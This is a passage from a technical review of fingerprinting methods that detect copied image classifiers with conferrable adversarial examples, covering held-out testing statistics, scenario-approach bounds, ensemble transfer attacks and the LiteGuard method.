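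If the owner called the first 18 models surrogates and another 18 references, the perturbation would have a conferrability score of 1 on these 36 models and 0 on new ones, even though both groups contain the same kind of model. Real classifiers have far more in common than these models do, which is why CEM's perturbations work on many unseen surrogates. An owner could check the score by shuffling the 36 models into two random groups and repeating the search. If the score is again close to 1, a near-perfect score on the ensemble is not evidence that the perturbation exploits anything specific to copies.

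CEM's final filter does not help with this, because it scores the images on the same 36 models.

### What a test on held-out models can establish

Let $p$ be the share of all surrogates on which a finished perturbation works. If $n$ held-out surrogates are independent draws from that population, the chance that it works on all of them is $p^n$. When it does, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. That leaves

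$$p\ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Held-out models, all meeting the condition | 95% lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 0.85 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

The same numbers apply to references. If none of five held-out references outputs $t$, up to 45% of all references might still do so. If "about 1" means at least 0.95, the owner needs 59 held-out surrogates and 59 held-out references, all of which must behave as required. If one failure is allowed in a group, that group needs 93 models.

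Models from the search cannot count towards $n$, because the formula assumes that the owner fixed the perturbation before looking at the models' answers. The search selected the perturbation because it made those models output $t$. In the coin-toss example, counting the 18 models in the ensemble would give a lower bound of 0.85, although the true share is practically zero.

Testing many perturbations on held-out models and keeping the ones that pass causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an owner has 100 perturbations that each work on 70% of surrogates. About 17 of them will work on all five held-out surrogates by luck, though they are no better than the other 83. The owner can test these 17 on fresh models or demand stronger evidence from the start. Dividing the 5% error equally among the 100 perturbations raises the number of held-out models needed for a share of 0.95 from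 59 to 149, so testing 100 times as many perturbations takes only about 2.5 times as many models.

Testing more images does not make up for testing few models. Lukas and colleagues tested up to 100 images on five unseen surrogates, which gives as many as 500 answers, all from the same five models. If a fifth of all copies come from a method that resists nearly every image, there is a 33% chance that none of the five models is such a copy.

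The held-out models must also be independent draws. Suppose an owner tests 20 surrogates, five from each of four architectures, and all of them output $t$. If the 20 models were independent, the lower bound would be 0.86. But if the architecture alone determines whether the perturbation works, the owner has only four independent observations, and the bound is 0.47.

A result on held-out models holds only for the population those models came from. Lukas and colleagues found that reference models trained on CINIC gave the expected answers much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. Testing only on the CINIC models would have made their fingerprint look more specific than it is.

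### Guarantees from the search models alone

Control engineers have a method, called the scenario approach, that gives a guarantee without a separate test set. It draws $N$ cases at random, finds the best solution that meets the condition in every case, and bounds the probability $V$ that this solution fails in a new case. For convex problems with $d$ free numbers, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

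$$\Pr[V>\eta]\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\eta^i(1-\eta)^{N-i}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\eta$. Some convex problems reach this bound exactly, so no bound that depends only on $N$, $d$ and $\eta$ can be lower.

In one example, the cases are 1,650 random points in a plane, and the solution is the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. A strip has three parameters (slope, height and width). The bound gives 99.999% confidence that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from, whatever that distribution is.

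The number of free values, $d$, matters because at most $d$ of the cases determine the solution to a convex problem. Removing any of the other cases would leave the solution unchanged, so these other cases provide evidence much as held-out cases do.

A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 free values. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of surrogates fail, the formula requires about 63,000 surrogates. A simpler formula, quoted in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024), is easier to calculate but asks for more cases than necessary:

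$$N\ge\frac{2}{\eta}\Big(\ln\frac1c+d\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With $\eta=c=0.05$, this gives about 123,000 surrogates. With CEM's 18 surrogates, the exact bound equals 1, so it is useless.

A search with few free numbers needs far fewer models. It needs 311 with ten free numbers and 59 with one, the same as a held-out test. AnaFP uses other models only to choose a distance, so its search has far less room to overfit. But the bound would apply to AnaFP only if each copy output $t$ over a single unbroken range of distances, which a neural network is not guaranteed to do.

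Convexity is a serious restriction for the full problem too. With linear models, the surrogate condition is convex because $t$ must have a higher logit than every other class, and each comparison is a linear inequality. The reference condition is not convex once there are three classes, even with linear models. Suppose a reference's logits are 0 for $t$, $\delta-0.5$ for dog and $-\delta-0.5$ for cat. It answers dog at $\delta=1$ and cat at $\delta=-1$, but $t$ at $\delta=0$. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the standard bound does not carry over, because there is no limit on the number of cases that can determine the solution.

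Later versions of the theory cover non-convex problems by evaluating each solution after the search. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) give a guarantee that depends on the cases actually drawn. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends the theory to properties that the search did not enforce. The bound depends on $k$, the smallest number of cases that would have produced the same solution on their own. Under this bound, if five surrogates are enough to reproduce a perturbation found with 100, the perturbation fails on at most about 13% of new surrogates, with 95% confidence. If the search used only 18 surrogates, the limit is 60%.

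To certify a property that the search did not enforce, the owner adds to $k$ the cases in which the solution lacks it. This would suit a search that lowers a smooth loss in the hope that nearly all surrogates then output $t$. Each surrogate that does not output $t$ would count towards $k$.

However, the search result must not depend on the order of the cases. Adding cases that the solution already handles must leave it unchanged, and adding a case that it fails must change it. CEM does not follow these rules, because a 19th surrogate that already outputs $t$ still shifts the ensemble's average and therefore the final perturbation. An exact solver for the smallest perturbation would follow them if it broke ties in a fixed way, but exact solvers cannot handle dozens of large networks at once.

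Holding out some models for testing is simpler. *Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) alternates between searching for a solution on $N$ cases and testing it on separate ones until a solution passes. An owner who does this accepts a search with no guarantee of its own and relies on tests on the held-out models to detect bad perturbations.

### How success grows with the ensemble

Liu and colleagues measured how much each additional model helps a targeted attack. They collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers, ranging from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recent transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 models. They changed 100 images by at most 8/255 in the infinity norm, targeting cat, car, ship, deer and bird in turn. They ran the Common Weakness method for 40 steps, combined with random changes to the image's frequency components. They then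 tested the changed images on seven classifiers outside the ensemble, chosen to differ from its members in architecture and settings.

The success rate on these classifiers rose with the logarithm of the ensemble size $T$:

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

Each doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. For a given target class, $\alpha$ depends on the architecture of the tested model, while $C$ also depends on the attack's settings. The mean squared error of the fit is between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so the measured rates typically differ from the line by 5 or 6 percentage points. Results for small ensembles varied the most, because they depended heavily on which models were included.

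A success rate that grows with the logarithm of the number of models rises slowly. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time with 64 models and gains 8 points with every doubling, reaching 95% would take more than 1,300 models. Liu and colleagues found rates in this region when they compared two attacks on three of the tested classifiers. With car and ship as targets, the stronger attack succeeded on 58% to 79% of images. The logarithmic law must also break down eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In their untargeted tests, they had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to keep the rate below that limit.

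The pattern held for other methods that reduce gradient conflict and for several defended classifiers. Larger ensembles improved attack success by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before classifying them. Liu and colleagues report a similar trend when using ensembles of image encoders to attack commercial models that describe images in words.

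This result only partly helps an owner. The tested classifiers are not copies of any model in the ensemble, so in copy detection they would be references. The law shows that a perturbation fitted to many independent models also works on other independent models, but under the reference condition the perturbation must not work on references.

The perturbations suggest why. As the ensemble grew, they looked more like the target class. With 64 models and a much larger budget of 64/255, they showed cat fur, tyres and antlers. Almost any good classifier would probably take antlers as evidence of a deer.

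Surrogates also share these general features, as well as some of the source's peculiarities. Adding only surrogates could therefore make the perturbation rely more on features that references also respond to. References in the ensemble counteract this, so it seems sensible to increase both groups together. The logarithmic law does not cover this case, because Liu and colleagues did not require the perturbation to leave any models unaffected.

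### What the convergence theorems assume

Liu and colleagues also prove how quickly the best perturbed image for an ensemble of $T$ models, $\hat x$, approaches the best one for the whole population of models, $x^*$. If the models are drawn independently and $\hat x$ converges to $x^*$, the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The excess loss, which is the population's average loss at $\hat x$ minus that at $x^*$, shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Quadrupling the number of models should therefore halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

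For cross-entropy, they derive an excess loss of about

$$\frac{D}{2T}$$

where $D$ is the number of input values. Their images have 150,528 values, so the formula predicts an excess of about 1,176 with 64 models. The losses in their experiments range from 0 to about 10. Even if the formula is right for enormous ensembles, it is no guide to the loss with 64 models.

There is also reason to doubt the formula itself, because it assumes that the covariance of the models' gradients at $x^*$ equals the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This equality cannot hold in general. If all the models were identical, their gradients would not vary and the covariance would be zero, but the loss could still curve. The $1/T$ rate does not depend on this assumption.

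The proof of both rates sets the gradient to zero at $\hat x$ and $x^*$, which is valid if the optimum lies inside the budget. In an infinity-norm attack, many pixels usually end at the limit, where the loss would keep falling if they could move further, so the gradient for those pixels is not zero.

A one-pixel example shows the difference this makes. Let model $i$ have the loss $(\delta-a_i)^2$, where the values $a_i$ average 0.5 over the population with a standard deviation of 0.4. Without a budget, the best $\delta$ for 16 models is the average of their $a_i$, which typically differs from the population optimum of 0.5 by about 0.1, as the theorem describes. With a budget of 0.1, the best $\delta$ for the population is 0.1. The best $\delta$ for the ensemble is almost always 0.1 too, because it differs only if the 16 values average less than 0.1, which is four standard errors below 0.5.

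A solution at the edge of the perturbation budget can therefore be more stable than the theorem predicts. A real perturbation has some pixels at the limit and others inside it, and the search may stop at a local minimum that is not close to $\hat x$.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent draws also fails, because all their models are public and pretrained on ImageNet. They regard the theorems as a sign of convergence and do not derive the logarithmic law from them.

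### Whether a more varied ensemble helps

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study untargeted attacks, which try to raise the loss on the correct label. Their transferability error is the highest average loss that any allowed perturbation could cause across the population, minus the average loss that the chosen perturbation causes. For squared error, with correct label $y$ and model output $f$, the average loss splits into two parts:

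$$\mathbb E[(f-y)^2]=(\mathbb E[f]-y)^2+\text{Var}(f)$$

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Increasing either raises the average loss, which reduces the transferability error. They therefore recommend ensembles of strong and diverse models.

This argument does not carry over well to a condition that nearly all models must meet. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a model is wrong when its output is negative. If two models both output −1, the average squared loss is 4 and both are wrong. If they output −3 and 1, the average loss doubles to 8, half of it from the variance, but only one model is wrong. The variance also describes how the population responds to the finished image, not how varied the ensemble was during the search.

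Their second result is an upper bound on the transferability error. It falls as the number of models $N$ grows and rises with the dependence between them. For independent models and losses between 0 and 1, the bound at 95% confidence is

$$4\mathcal R_N+\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{0.05}}$$

The term $\mathcal R_N$ measures the capacity to overfit, meaning how well one can make the models' losses match a random pattern of signs by choosing the input. The error can never exceed 1, but even without this term the bound is 3.1 for 18 models and stays above 1 until there are 171. Like the scenario bound, it supports using more models but is too loose to be useful for an ensemble of realistic size.

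Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks, varying the architecture, the image transformations and the strength of regularisation. They attacked a separate ResNet-18, whose error rate on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose as they increased the ensemble to as many as 18 models. The variance was only about a tenth of the loss during the attacks, and about a hundredth on CIFAR-10 as the ensemble grew, so disagreement between the models explains very little of the attack's improvement.

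Fully connected networks were added first and convolutional ones later, and the ResNet-18 target is convolutional. Some of the gain may therefore have come from adding models more like the target, rather than from adding more models. If so, a few surrogate copies made the way a competitor would make them could be more useful than many copies of another kind.

### Small perturbations and transfer

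The goal is to find the smallest perturbation, but the smallest one for a single model rarely works on another. In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) ran six minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and FAB, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. All six fooled that network on every image. The same perturbed images succeeded at most 5.6% of the time on four other networks with various defences, and almost never on an adversarially trained one. These attacks stop at the first network's decision boundary, and other networks have different boundaries.

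The four networks are again independent models, so the result suggests that minimum-norm perturbations tend not to fool reference models. It does not show how well they work on copies, whose decision boundaries should be closer to the source model's.

HORNET searches for the smallest perturbation that transfers. It runs a fixed-budget attack on a source network and tests the resulting image on the target network. It doubles the budget until the target gives a wrong answer, then bisects to find a smaller budget that still works. Each trial requires a new run of the attack and one query to the target, and the bisection is limited to 20 queries. With projected gradient descent as the attack, HORNET fooled the four defended networks on 93.5% to 100% of images.

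HORNET uses the target's outputs to choose the budget, so these results are not held out. It keeps whichever perturbation worked on that target, and the bisection leaves the image about as close as the search allows to the point where the attack fails. A slightly different copy of the target might well classify the image correctly. Each target also gets its own perturbation, whereas the copy-detection problem needs one that works on many models.

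HORNET's ensemble version has a similar limitation. It attacks several source networks separately and keeps the smallest perturbation that works on the target. Against a network that purifies its inputs, this raised APGD's success rate in the infinity norm from 53.9% to 98.4%, but it also gives the attack more attempts. Five independent attempts that each succeed 53.9% of the time would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the gain does not show that any single perturbation generalises better.

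The reported perturbation sizes should also be treated with caution. For the adversarially trained network, Wu and colleagues list a median infinity norm of 0.003 with HORNET and APGD, the same as for attacking the source. A simple line search that raised the same attack's budget in steps of 0.02 needed a median of 0.22. If budgets near 0.003 usually worked, the line search should usually have stopped at 0.02. The larger figure is more believable for a network trained to resist such changes, and it is far above the budgets that Lukas and colleagues use on CIFAR-10.

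An owner could still use HORNET's search over budgets by replacing the single target with a set of validation models. For each budget, the owner would run CEM and count how many validation surrogates and how many validation references output $t$. The owner could reasonably choose the smallest budget at which, say, 19 of 20 surrogates output $t$ and few references do. The same models could help to choose CEM's loss weights. Because the validation models would then be part of the search, the final test would need other surrogates and references that had no influence on the perturbation, the budget or the weights.

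## The cost of the models and ways to need fewer

An owner who searches for conferrable examples pays for each model in the optimisation ensemble twice. Training it is a one-time expense, but every search step then needs a gradient through it. With $K$ models in the ensemble, $n$ inputs and $I$ steps per input, the total cost is

$$K\,C+n\,I\,(K+1)\,g$$

Here $C$ is the compute needed to train one model, and $g$ is the compute needed for one forward and backward pass on a single image. The extra 1 counts the source model.

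### Training costs more than searching

For their searches, Lukas and colleagues trained 36 models on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet32. The 2020 CINIC study used 72 models (44 surrogates and 28 references), some of them only for testing. The team trained them on a single graphics processor and used images of 32 by 32 pixels because it lacked the computing power for larger ones.

If each CIFAR-10 model goes through the 50,000 training images 200 times, training takes 10 million forward and backward passes per model, or 360 million for 36 models. A search of 300 steps takes 11,100 such passes per input, so 100 inputs take 1.1 million, about 0.3% of the training total. If only one candidate in ten survives the final filter, the share rises to 3%. Halving the number of trained models would therefore save far more computation than halving the search.

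Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, timed seven ensemble attacks that use four ImageNet classifiers. The fastest took 0.03 seconds per image and the slowest 0.91. One attack, CSA, also required retraining the four classifiers, which took 69.6 hours each. At 0.51 seconds per image, CSA could have produced about two million adversarial images in those 278 hours.

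Search time matters more to an owner who can download models instead of training them. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) report that generating one perturbed image took 2.4 seconds with four models, 9.6 with ten and 18 with twenty. Memory can also limit the ensemble. The attacks tested by Zou and colleagues used 4.5 to 22.3 gigabytes for batches of 20 images.

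### Why surrogates are harder to get than references

Cai and colleagues counted 56 public ImageNet classifiers in a single software library. Any of them could serve as a reference for a private ImageNet classifier. The owner has to make every surrogate, because nobody publishes copies of a private model. An owner who trains a new source model from scratch can reuse the references but needs new surrogates, because the old ones are copies of the previous model.

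Some surrogates take little compute to make. Pruning only deletes weights, and fine-tuning can be short, but distillation trains a whole new network. AnaFP and IrisFP both did badly on distilled copies, so an owner who saves compute by making only pruned and fine-tuned surrogates leaves out the copies that are hardest to detect.

Public models don't help if they use different image classes from the source model. Lukas and colleagues suggest that an owner who tries several architectures may end up with a set of surrogates and references anyway. Most of these would be references, though, because the owner would train them on the true labels.

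### What one more model is worth

In the transfer attacks of Liu and colleagues, success grew with the logarithm of the ensemble size. If the same holds elsewhere, going from 32 to 64 models raises success as much as going from 1 to 2. At 8 percentage points per doubling, the second model adds 8 points, while each of the last 32 adds a quarter of a point on average. Cutting an ensemble from 36 models to 18 would then lower success by only 8 points and halve the training. The logarithmic law does not cover searches for perturbations that must leave reference models unaffected, but AnaFP's results also levelled off at about six models per pool.

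Using too few models may still weaken the attack. C-BIM's conferrability score exceeded that of the best ordinary attack by 0.27 on CINIC, but by only 0.07 on ImageNet32 (0.419 against 0.352). Lukas and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet32 search overfitted because it had fewer models. ImageNet32 also had ten times as many classes, so the number of models may not fully explain the smaller gain.

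### Checkpoints from one training run

A checkpoint is a snapshot of a network's weights partway through training. Saving one takes almost no extra compute, so a single training run can supply many ensemble members.

CSA uses seven checkpoints from each of its four networks, for an ensemble of 28. Zou and colleagues compared it with a plain average of four finished networks in untargeted attacks with a budget of 8/255. With the strongest of their three main base attacks, the checkpoints raised the success rate from 50.0% to 60.3% on nine transformers and from 63.5% to 69.0% on eight convolutional networks.

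However, an attack called SMER reached 72.1% and 78.5% with only the four finished networks. SMER steps through the networks one at a time, adjusting their weights in the ensemble. It takes about 23 times as long per image as plain averaging, which is worthwhile when training takes most of the compute.

More than half of CSA's 69.6 hours per network went into choosing the checkpoints. Each of the 100 training epochs took about 20 minutes, and comparing the network's accuracy on training and validation images added another 21.8 minutes per epoch. An owner who saves checkpoints at regular intervals avoids the comparison.

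Checkpoints from one training run have the drawback of resembling one another, because they share the same random starting weights and the same order of training images. Checkpoints of the source model are also poor substitutes for distilled copies, because an input could work on every checkpoint by relying on a detail of the weights that no distilled copy acquires.

### Random variants of one network

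Dropout can produce variants of a network without further training. CEM applies dropout only to the models' output scores. A method called Ghost Networks applies it throughout a network and also perturbs the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Each search step can then use a different variant.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, tested on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The ensemble attacks nominally used all four convolutional networks. But one of these attacks, Ghost Networks, probably used only variants of ResNet-50, because it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images and Inception-v3, another of the four, on only 51.6%.

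Random variants of the source network helped little against the four transformers, which no attack used in its search. A basic attack on an unmodified ResNet-50 succeeded on 23% of images on average, compared with 25% for Ghost Networks and 54% for an attack on a plain average of the four networks used in the search. Random variants might stand in for lightly pruned copies of the source, but they cannot show how a separately trained network would respond.

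### Sampling from a Bayesian posterior

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the attacker's uncertainty about the target's weights. Even an attacker who knows the architecture and the training images does not know the random starting weights or the order of the images. The posterior distribution describes which weights are plausible given the training data. The attack draws $m$ sets of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ from it and minimises the average probability of the correct label $y$:

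$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta_k)$$

Nobody can sample exactly from the posterior of a large network, so Gubri and colleagues use an approximation that divides one training run into cycles. Each cycle begins with a high learning rate, which moves the network away from its previous solution. The rate then falls, and the method adds noise to the updates and saves several sets of weights. The samples therefore come from several solutions and the area around each.

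On ImageNet, this reached a 94% success rate with 2.4 exaflops of training (an exaflop here is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), compared with 11.6 for separately trained networks. In one infinity-norm test with a known architecture, matching the samples took an average of 4.34 separately trained networks and 2.51 times as much training computation. The samples therefore took about as much computation as training 1.7 separate networks.

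The method is less certain to reduce the training needed when the architecture is unknown. With the same amount of training, its effect on the success rate then ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 83.2. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the target's training set. An owner could adapt it by running it once on the true labels to produce references and once on the source model's answers to produce surrogates. Other architectures would need further runs. The references would all be trained on the owner's images, so this approach would not cover references trained on other data.

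Gubri and colleagues save search time too. Each step uses the gradient of only one sample per architecture, so more samples do not make a step slower. A similar trick would suit C-BIM, whose loss is the conferrability product for the target class with its sign reversed. Let $s_i$ and $r_j$ be the probabilities that surrogate $i$ and reference $j$ give the target. With 18 models in each group,

$$\frac1{18^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_i(1-r_j)=\Big(\frac1{18}\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(1-\frac1{18}\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

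Choosing one surrogate and one reference at random for each step gives the correct gradient on average, with two passes per step instead of 36. The gradient is noisier, so the search would need more steps. The same shortcut would bias CEM's steps, because CEM applies a softmax and a logarithm to the products.

### How the ensemble methods compare

The 2026 benchmark includes MBA, a newer Bayesian method that gets its posterior from a single fine-tuning run. LGV also continues training an existing network, but at a high learning rate, and collects the models produced along the way. AdaEA reweights the ensemble members during the search and reduces conflict between their gradients. SASD-WS retrains a network to have a flatter loss and scales its weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned models.

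The table gives success rates in percent. The columns for all 13 models and defences include the networks that the attacks used. The transformer columns give averages over the four transformers, which the attacks did not use.

| Method | Untargeted, all 13 | Untargeted, transformers | Targeted, all 13 | Targeted, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.8 | 54 | 26.2 | 1 |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9 | 25 | – | – |
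| LGV | 58.8 | 45 | – | – |
| MBA | 74.1 | 71 | 40.5 | 41 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 54 | 8.0 | 0 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 54 | 9.6 | 4 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 55 | – | – |
| Common Weakness | 59.7 | 40 | – | – |
| SASD-WS | – | – | 42.2 | 38 |

MBA has the best untargeted results and is a close second to SASD-WS in the targeted average. On the transformers alone, it has the best results in both settings. Sampling many models around an existing network therefore looks like the most promising of these ways to need fewer models, although SASD-WS does almost as well by improving the network itself.

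Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weighting and gradient correction beat a plain average. In the untargeted tests, AdaEA beats the plain average by only 0.3 points, and SVRE, SMER and the Common Weakness method do worse than the average. In the targeted tests, AdaEA reached the target on only 0.5% of images on VGG-16, one of the four networks in its own ensemble, so its search failed even before any transfer to other models.

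SMER did much better against plain averaging in tests by Zou and colleagues, which used a smaller budget and an ensemble of two transformers and two convolutional networks. Adjusting for differences between models may therefore matter more when the models are of different kinds. Their own attack, NAMEA, exploits such differences by combining two gradients, one computed from the whole image and the other computed after covering the area that a model relies on most. NAMEA kept its lead when they varied the number of base models and the mix of architectures. That lead doesn't show how many models NAMEA saves, which would require comparing its results with small ensembles to a rival's results with larger ones.

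None of these attacks has to leave any model unaffected. On unrelated transformers, the plain average reached its target on about 1% of images and MBA on 41%, so a method that transfers better also violates the reference condition more often. An owner would need to include sampled references as well as sampled surrogates in the search.

### Reweighting a small ensemble with query feedback

Cai and colleagues make better use of a small ensemble by querying the target model for its scores. Their method, BASES, gives each member a weight and minimises the weighted sum of the members' losses. If the resulting image fails on the target model, BASES tries both raising and lowering one weight, computes an image for each change, and keeps the image that scores better on the target. It then moves on to the next weight. With 20 members, the search adjusts only 20 numbers.

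The tests used ImageNet classifiers outside the ensemble, with chosen target classes and a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. Against VGG-19, an attack built on 20 members succeeded on 54% of images when all members had equal weight. Adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries, and images needed three queries on average. Success was lower with four members but rose quickly with more queries.

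An owner testing for copies cannot use this method to adjust the inputs until the suspect model gives the expected answers, because an independent model would then be flagged as a copy too. For example, BASES made VGG-19 give the target class on nearly every image, although VGG-19 was not a copy of any model in the ensemble.

As with HORNET's search over budgets, the owner could use validation models in place of the target, in this case to choose how much weight to give each ensemble member. The method needs only scores from the validation models, so one of them could be a commercial service with the same classes, even though its parameters are secret. Validation surrogates would still take as many resources to make as any other surrogates.

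### LiteGuard

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed AnaFP, makes the largest saving in fingerprinting so far. It adapts MetaV, an earlier method that does not look for a fixed wrong answer. MetaV instead trains a set of inputs together with a verifier, a small neural network that takes a suspect model's outputs on all the inputs and estimates whether the suspect is a copy. Both the inputs and the verifier can easily overfit when there are few models to learn from.

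LiteGuard gives each input its own verifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's outputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-100, an input has 3,072 values and its verifier has 100 learned weights, so each pair has 3,172 numbers to learn. MetaV trains 100 inputs jointly with its verifier, so it has 307,200 numbers to learn for the inputs alone.

For an input $x$ with verifier $v$, each training step lowers

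$$-\tfrac12\log v(M(x))-\log v(S(x))-\tfrac32\log\big(1-v(R(x))\big)$$

where $M$ is the source, and $S$ and $R$ are models drawn at random from a set of pirated models and a set of independent ones. The first two terms push the verifier's result towards 1 on the source and its copies, and the last pushes it towards 0 on independent models. Each step needs gradients through only three models, compared with 37 for CEM on CIFAR-10. A suspect's final score is the average result over 100 verifiers.

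In the main experiment, each set contains one trained model and its checkpoints. The pirated set is the source model at different stages of training and includes no pirated copies, so the owner trains only one extra model. For the CIFAR-100 network, the checkpoints come from every 20th epoch between 400 and 600. On two other tasks, collecting checkpoints from too early in training brought in nearly random models, and starting too late brought in ones almost identical to the finished model.

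Yang and colleagues tested LiteGuard on 91 pirated models (the source, plus 15 copies for each of six modifications) and 100 independent ones. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard's AUC was 0.936, compared with 0.845 for ADV-TRA and 0.676 for MetaV. MetaV also had only one trained model per set in this comparison, far fewer than it was designed for.

Both changes contributed to the improvement. Giving MetaV separate verifiers raised its AUC from 0.676 to 0.793, a gain of 0.117. LiteGuard with MetaV's shared verifier reached 0.809, a gain of 0.133 over MetaV. The two gains add up to 0.250, close to the full improvement of 0.260.

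On other tasks, LiteGuard needed only a fifth to a tenth as many trained models as MetaV for a similar AUC. When predicting properties of molecules, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.858 with two trained models per set, and MetaV reached 0.849 with ten. On a protein task, LiteGuard with one model per set beat MetaV with ten.

The molecule results also show that checkpoints do not fully replace separately trained models. Yang and colleagues filled each set of ten models with checkpoints. The AUC was 0.858 with two trained models per set and 0.944 with five.

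Distilled copies are again the weak point. LiteGuard's AUC for them on CIFAR-100 was 0.786, below ADV-TRA's 0.816, while its AUC for every other kind of copy was at least 0.955. This may be partly because the pirated set contained no distilled copies, and adding one would be an obvious thing to try.

The saving may not apply to conferrable examples. LiteGuard's loss doesn't limit how far an input may move from a real photograph, so its search has much more freedom than one limited to perturbations of 0.025. Its verifier can also use any pattern in a model's scores, whereas a conferrable example must make copies give one particular class. If a suspect service returned only its top class, the verifier would lose most of the information it uses.

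Using fewer models to find a perturbation does not reduce the number needed to test it. LiteGuard's fingerprint required one trained model besides the source, but testing it required another 190. Checkpoints and random variants cannot replace these test models, because models from the same training run are not independent samples from the population of possible copies.

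## Whether the solutions identify copied models

An owner who has a set of such inputs can use it to test a suspect model. The owner sends each of the $n$ inputs to the suspect service, records the class it returns and computes the matching rate, the share of inputs on which the suspect $\hat M$ gives the expected class:

$$\text{matching rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat M(x_i')=t_i]$$

If the rate reaches a threshold $\theta$, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy. The owner may miss a copy whose rate is below the threshold, or falsely accuse the maker of an independent model whose rate reaches it. Suppose three copies have matching rates of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and three independent models have rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.80 misses one copy, while a threshold of 0.60 catches all three but also flags an independent model. No threshold avoids both errors,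 and the AUC is 0.89.

Using many inputs makes the rate less dependent on luck. With a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, surrogates match on an average of 85% of CEM's inputs and references on 42%, and Lukas and colleagues set the threshold at 63%. With 100 inputs, the choice of inputs typically moves the rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, so the threshold is more than four standard deviations from both averages. With ten inputs, it would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the references' average. More inputs don't help if some copies really match less often than others.

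### CEM's results on unseen models

Lukas and colleagues tested 100 CEM inputs and 100 from IPGuard, an earlier method that places its inputs near the source model's decision boundary, on ten new surrogates, retrained on the source's outputs, and ten new references. CEM had an AUC of 1.0 and IPGuard had 0.63. IPGuard's inputs worked on surrogates 17.6% of the time and on references 16.3% of the time, so they barely distinguished the two groups. With CEM at a budget of 0.025, the gap between the two success rates was about 30 percentage points.

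CEM's result shows that some threshold separates these 20 models, but not that a threshold fixed beforehand would have done so. Even if one had, detecting all ten surrogates would only put the true detection rate above 74%, with 95% confidence. The surrogates were also retrained copies, like the ones in CEM's ensemble.

The team tested many other kinds of copy, three times each. They counted a copier as successful if the copy kept at least 85.55% test accuracy (the source had 89.3%) and its matching rate fell below the threshold. CEM's inputs identified copies after four kinds of fine-tuning and after pruning 70% or 80% of the weights. Pruning 90% cut the accuracy to 83.4%, too low to count as a success. The inputs also identified copies with DenseNet and VGG architectures, and copies made by three published extraction methods. One of those methods, Knockoff, produced copies with an average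 accuracy of 84.6%, which is below the team's minimum, so that result adds little evidence.

Copiers who used CINIC images instead of CIFAR-10 images produced less accurate copies that matched more often. Copies were harder to identify when the copier had the true labels for some images, but the test still worked when half of the labels were true. A model trained mostly on true labels is close to a reference model, so at some point whether it is a copy becomes a matter of degree.

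On ImageNet32, with a budget of 0.15, the matching rates varied with the architecture:

| Architecture | Retrained copy | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

Within each architecture, the copy's match rate is at least 36 points higher than the reference's. But the owner does not know the suspect model's architecture and needs one threshold for all of them, so the relevant gap is the 15 points between the VGG19 copy and the MobileNetV2 reference.

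### Why independent models match so often

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.025, reference models give the expected wrong class more than half the time. Lukas and colleagues found that the fingerprint most often connects similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. A model that misclassifies a cat is most likely to label it a dog, regardless of who trained the model.

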